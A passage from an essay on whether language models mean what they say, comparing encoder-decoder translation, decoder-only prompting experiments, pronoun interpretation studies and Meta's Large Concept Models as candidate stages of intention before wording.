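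The other part of the case is that reading and writing go through separate parts of the network. Speakers put a message into words, and listeners work out the message from the words. Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, suggest that the separate pathways of encoder-decoder models could in principle support separate representations for these two tasks. On this view, the encoder works out a message and the decoder puts it into words.

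### Translating a sentence about a bat

Suppose a system translates "The bat flew out of the cave" into German, which has different words for the animal ("die Fledermaus") and the sports equipment ("der Schläger"). The encoder turns the sentence into seven vectors, one for each word if no word gets split. The encoder has no causal mask, so the vector for "bat" can depend on "cave".

The decoder then has to begin the German sentence with an article, "Die" for the animal or "Der" for the equipment. It hasn't written any German words yet, so the information that makes "Die" more probable must come from the encoder's vectors through cross-attention. The decoder next writes "Fledermaus", probably drawing mainly on the vector for "bat", and finishes with "Die Fledermaus flog aus der Höhle."

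The encoder's vectors satisfy much of what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of the thought behind an utterance, since they differ according to the kind of bat and explain the choice of word. But a speaker could put a message in other words, and the encoder produces one vector per source word, so the vectors may preserve much of the original wording. That is a reason to regard them as a further encoding of form.

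Some encoders discard more of the wording. Meta's SONAR compresses a whole sentence into a single vector, and its decoder writes the translation from that vector alone. *Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, which covers 4,200 language varieties. Training moves the vectors for a sentence and its translations close together, and pushes apart the vectors for sentences that look alike but differ in meaning.

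Janeiro and colleagues then added speech in 177 languages by training a second encoder to give each recording the same vector as its transcript. They never trained this encoder on translated speech, yet the system reached 97% of the performance of SeamlessM4T, an established speech translation model. A vector that works this well for text and speech in so many languages can't mainly encode wording.

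Qiu, Duquenne and Schwenk (2026), in *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment*, extend SONAR's multilingual vectors to images and video. They trained a vision encoder on about 14 million captioned images and videos, so that the vector for a video came close to SONAR's vector for its caption. SONAR's text decoder could then describe new videos. This weakens a reply Bender and Koller could make, that a vector shared by many languages still only relates strings to other strings. As in Søgaard's experiment with pictures, though, the researchers supplied the pairs that linked text to images and video.

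SONAR also processes each sentence on its own, so "It's cold in here" gets the same vector whether a guest wants the host to close the window or is describing a wine cellar. The vector can represent at most what the sentence means, but the guest's message also includes a request. An encoder that processed the whole conversation might represent that request too.

### Whose message it is

When a court interpreter translates a defendant's statement as "I was at home", the defendant is claiming to have been at home, not the interpreter. A translation system could likewise pass on a message without intending anything itself. This is more plausible than the idea that a chatbot speaks as a proxy for its developers, because the author of the source text did decide what to say.

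If the system drops a "not", its English sentence still has a meaning, but the defendant didn't mean it, and there is no reason to think the system did. Some sources also have no author. Suppose someone photographs the ants' trail that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" and has a system translate the words. The encoder produces the same vectors as it would for Luke's text message, but only the translation of Luke's message conveys what someone meant. The vectors therefore can't account for this difference. A source is a message because someone meant something by it, and no encoder can add that.

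The input to a data-to-text system may be just figures that the designers wanted the text to report, rather than an earlier sentence that someone meant. The system can also add information that isn't in its input. Given the score "Leeds 2, York 1", it might write that Leeds won with a late goal, because match reports often mention late goals. A decoder with cross-attention is still a language model, and its design doesn't restrict it to the information the encoder supplies.

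Whether the output has to match a source also depends more on the task than on the model's design. If a user asks an encoder-decoder model for a poem about a hedgehog, the encoder processes only the request, so the poem has no source to match. But when a chatbot translates a sentence, the translation has to match the original.

### The prompt as a source

A decoder-only model also builds a representation of its input before it writes. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) say in *Beyond Decoder-only* that chatbots broadly follow the same analyse-then-generate pattern as older translation systems. The model first computes and stores the attention keys and values for every token in the prompt, then uses them as it writes. The causal mask prevents the vector for "bat" from using information from "cave", but the position where the model predicts "Die" can use information from both words.

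Luo and colleagues also built a translation system that used a decoder-only language model as its encoder. They connected this model to a small decoder through an adaptor, which combined vectors from several of the model's layers and reduced their size. Its translations matched or beat those of a range of other systems, and it ran 2.4 to 6.5 times as fast. If a language model's vectors can give a separate decoder something to express, they can presumably do the same when the language model writes the translation itself.

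People don't seem to need a strict separation either. Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025) mention in *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* that the classic theory of language in the brain assigned speaking and understanding to distinct pathways, but researchers have since rejected such a sharp division. Nobody concludes from this that people don't mean what they say.

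An encoder without a decoder, by contrast, produces no utterance. In a search, for example, it may only supply the vectors that a program uses to match a sentence with its translation. Qiu and colleagues report that the newer SONAR encoder led to the wrong match 0.65% of the time, rising to 6.14% when the candidates included deliberately confusing ones. Such mistakes may show that the encoder does not capture part of a sentence's meaning. But it makes no sense to ask whether the encoder was sincere or what it was trying to tell anyone. We can ask whether it understands without deciding whether it speaks, much as we could with someone silently following a conversation.

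### Writing a poem and rating one

Even if a decoder-only model uses the same weights to read and to write, it might use them differently. Marklová and colleagues tested this in July 2026 by having a base model, Llama-3.1-8B, write poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals. They recorded the probability the model gave each token as it wrote, then fed the same poems back to it after a different prompt and recorded the probabilities again. The new prompt was either another request for a poem or a request for a rating or opinion of a poem. The model never produced a rating, because the researchers were only measuring how the prompt affected the probabilities of the poem's tokens.

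The test used four writing prompts and three rating prompts. Switching between two writing prompts changed a token's probability by an average of 0.010 to 0.024, depending on the pair, while switching between a writing prompt and a rating prompt changed it by 0.028 to 0.040. Overall, the second kind of switch produced changes about 1.8 times as large as the first. In four other models, the ratio ranged from 1.5 to 2.1. Marklová and colleagues conclude that the prompt alone can produce something like the human distinction between production and perception, even in a decoder-only model.

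The result is consistent, but it may reflect the prompts more than the roles, since the model could simply be predicting what usually follows each request. After "please rate the poem", a rating is a likely continuation, so the opening words of a poem become less probable. That would explain why the difference was largest at the start of the poems and shrank as they went on.

Wording also made a considerable difference within the writing role. Replacing "Please write a poem" with "I would like you to write a poem" changed the probabilities by an average of 0.010, while a request from a parent whose child wanted to hear a poem changed them by 0.023. The smallest difference across roles was only about 17% larger than the largest difference between writing prompts. The probabilities under writing and rating prompts were also correlated at 0.97 to 0.98. Marklová and colleagues acknowledge that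 they can't say how meaningful the difference is.

A better control would keep the model in the writing role but change what text is likely to come next, for example by asking for a deliberately bad poem or for a short introduction followed by a poem. If these prompts changed the probabilities as much as the rating prompts did, a difference in roles would not be needed to explain the result.

### Who "he" is

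Lam and colleagues studied a difference that depends more clearly on whether someone is speaking or listening. When people continue a story after "John praised Bill", they usually mention Bill next, since he presumably did something to earn the praise. If the continuation has to begin with "He", they choose John more often than they do without the pronoun. The usual explanation is that readers consider why the writer used a pronoun, and writers use pronouns more readily for the subject of the previous sentence.

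Bayes' rule shows how this works:

P(John | "he") = P("he" | John) × P(John) / P("he")

Suppose writers mention John next 30% of the time and Bill 70% of the time, and use "he" for 80% of mentions of John but only 40% of mentions of Bill. The probability of "he" is then 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.52. Seeing "he" raises the probability that the writer means John from 30% to 0.24 / 0.52, or about 46%. A speaker doesn't need this calculation, because she already knows whom she means.

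Lam and colleagues tested two Llama models, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o on 271 verbs, using four kinds of prompt with each model. The human pattern appeared in only six of the sixteen combinations of model and prompt, and was close to its human size in only one. In that combination, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered yes-or-no questions about whether the next sentence, or the pronoun, referred to the subject. It chose the subject more often when it had to interpret a pronoun, by 20.8 percentage points after verbs like "infuriated" and 31 points after verbs like "praised". The increases in people were 16.8 and 35.2 points. But the verb affected the model's choices much less than it affects people's.

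These results suggest that the models of the time didn't reliably separate the two roles. The results may understate what the models could do, because the prompts had them answer questions about sentences, which is a different skill from interpreting sentences. Still, the models resembled people least when they continued the story, the same task people had done.

Brain scans provide a more indirect comparison. Yamashita and Nishimoto (2026), in *Transformer intermediate states reveal representational divergence between conversational production and comprehension*, analysed the brain activity of eight Japanese speakers during natural conversation. They took 13 kinds of internal state from one layer of GPT-NeoX, a decoder-only model, and checked which kind best predicted activity at each point in the brain. With eight seconds of context, the most frequent best predictor was the attention queries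 for speaking (15.2% of points) and the information that attention had gathered for listening (15.9%).

An even split among 13 kinds would give each about 7.7%, so these preferences are real but modest. GPT-NeoX processed the speaking and listening transcripts in the same way, so the difference came from the people. The study suggests that different parts of one transformer's computation can resemble speaking and listening. It does not suggest that the model switches between them when it finishes a prompt and begins its reply.

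### Choosing a sentence before its words

In 2024 Meta built a model that chooses what its next sentence will say before it chooses any of the words. Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024), in *Large Concept Models*, compare this to a researcher who gives the same talk several times, with the same sequence of ideas but different words, perhaps even in different languages. Their Large Concept Model works in three stages:

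1. The SONAR encoder turns each sentence so far into a vector, which they call a concept.
2. The Large Concept Model predicts the vector of the next sentence.
3. The SONAR decoder turns that vector into words, in whichever language the user wants.

The encoder and decoder stay fixed, and only the middle stage learns. The model is still autoregressive, but it generates one sentence at a time instead of one token.

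The simplest way to train it is to minimise the squared distance between the predicted vector and the real one, but this worked badly. Suppose a story is equally likely to continue with "She accepted" or "She refused", whose vectors are a and b. The prediction with the lowest expected error is (a + b)/2, halfway between them, which may not correspond to any sensible sentence. Barrault and colleagues had more success with diffusion, in which the model starts from random noise and gradually removes the noise to produce one plausible vector.

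They trained a 7-billion-parameter version and tested it on summarising news articles. On one collection, its summaries overlapped more with human ones than those of the similarly sized Llama-3.1-8B did, scoring 23.7 to Llama's 20.4. But they were much less fluent, scoring 0.68 on an automatic measure, compared with 0.94 for Llama's summaries and 0.99 for human ones.

In another experiment, the model also predicted a vector describing the topic of the coming paragraph, in effect an explicit plan. This raised the average coherence of its writing from 2.74 to 2.82 on a scale from 0 to 5. The improvement was statistically significant but small, and the Llama model that scored coherence had also generated the topic descriptions used in training.

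An outside test was less favourable. Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025), in *SONAR-LLM*, trained several kinds of model on simple children's stories and had GPT-4o grade the models' own stories. At the largest size, 900 million parameters, an ordinary token model scored 9.1 for grammar and 8.1 for coherence, while the diffusion version of the Large Concept Model scored 3.9 and 2.9. A hybrid that predicted sentence vectors but learned from errors in the resulting tokens scored 7.1 and 6.0. These were small models, so the gap might differ at the size Meta used.

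Researchers have developed the idea further, sometimes with much smaller concepts. Qiu and colleagues extended the Large Concept Model to images and video. The Intern-NCP Team's *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (September 2026) describes a model with 8.9 billion parameters that predicts concepts alongside tokens. Each concept is the average of the vectors for four successive tokens, and the model uses its predicted concept to help choose the next words.

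After the first stage of training, this model scored 2.45 points higher on average than OLMo-3-7B, the token model it was based on, but the lead fell to 0.59 points after the second stage. Some of the advantage probably comes from its additional parameters. In a shorter comparison, an ordinary model of the same size predicted text slightly better, though it needed more computation. A group of four tokens also doesn't necessarily express a thought. "The bat flew out of the cave" might be divided into "The bat flew out" and "of the cave", neither of which a person would set out to say.

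The original Large Concept Model is therefore the better test of whether a stage before the words could count as an intention. It produces a vector for each sentence before any of the sentence's words, and that vector shapes all of them. Researchers had to search for a representation like this in Claude's rhymes, but the Large Concept Model has one for each sentence by design. It also avoids Hattiangadi and Schoubye's objection that the tokens a model might draw share no underlying thought, because its decoder can express the same vector in English or Vietnamese.

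However, diffusion begins with random noise, so the model might arrive at "She accepted" on one run and "She refused" on the next. This moves the random choice from the words to the thought. That may not matter in a story, since a novelist could also decide either way. But if someone asks whether the last train has left, a speaker's answer should depend on what she believes, and choosing a vector before the words doesn't show that the model based its choice on a belief.

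The vector also leaves out why someone says the sentence. A guest who wants the window closed might say "It's cold in here" or "Could you shut the window?", which would have quite different SONAR vectors. Her intention explains why she would say either one, so it can't be identical to either vector. If a Large Concept Model had such an intention, it would be in the middle stage, where the model selects the vector. Researchers could look there for a state that led to both sentences when the window was open, and check whether changing that state made the model stop asking.
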